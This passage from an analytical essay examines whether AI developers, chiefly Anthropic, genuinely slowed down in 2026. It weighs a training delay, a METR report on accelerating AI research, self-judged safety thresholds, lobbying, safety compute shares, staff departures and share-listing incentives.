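Of these, the training delay has the best support. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic told investors in October that it had put off training a model for more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. However, Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough to resume training.

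METR's report is the strongest outside evidence on any of these companies in 2026, but it is about acceleration, not restraint. Readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster. In some race models, transparency helps rivals trust each other, but publishing these details could also speed them up.

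Anthropic's remaining commitments include a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the report raised the question of whether the company has crossed it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment. A condition like this has less force if the developer it binds also decides whether it has been met.

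Anthropic's lobbying can also be compared with its public statements. In November, Amodei called for mandatory testing, a legal speed limit and freedom for American states to pass stricter laws. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress, which Politico reported on in October. The draft would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after Politico's report, Anthropic said it would revise the part about state rules.

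Anthropic says that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety, according to The Indian Express. In Gan's model, safety gets 5% of all computing power, including what customers use. If research took about half of Anthropic's total, as Gan assumes for a racing laboratory, safety would get about 3% of the total.

### Other explanations for restraint

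Incidents, staff, regulators and investors all put pressure on the developers in the same few months, so it is hard to say what caused any one decision. In September, the Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that developers might lose control of the systems they were racing to build. Another employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety. Reuters reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. A company might have announced much the same pauses just to keep its staff and avoid new laws.

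Share sales also affect a developer's incentive to slow down. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. The shares rose by 15.9% that day, although index funds also had to buy the stock at the close. In September, Altman had suggested that OpenAI might postpone its own planned listing to focus on safety. If investors reward visible caution, a developer can profit from a short delay whatever its aims. If they mostly reward growth, a planned listing makes a real slowdown more expensive.

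The two developers that announced the clearest pauses in training, OpenAI and Anthropic, also had the most prominent incidents, led the field and were preparing to sell shares. Six developers are too few to show which of these factors led to the pauses. If OpenAI's account of its September pause is accurate, competition does not always stop a developer from slowing down alone. Anthropic withdrew its pledge and accelerated despite its high ranking for safety.

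These events are not enough to determine how much developers' aims matter. It would help to see a developer slow down for a long time after a year with no incident or share sale, while outside evaluators confirmed what it was doing. It would be equally useful to see what other developers did if evaluators confirmed that the leader had stopped.
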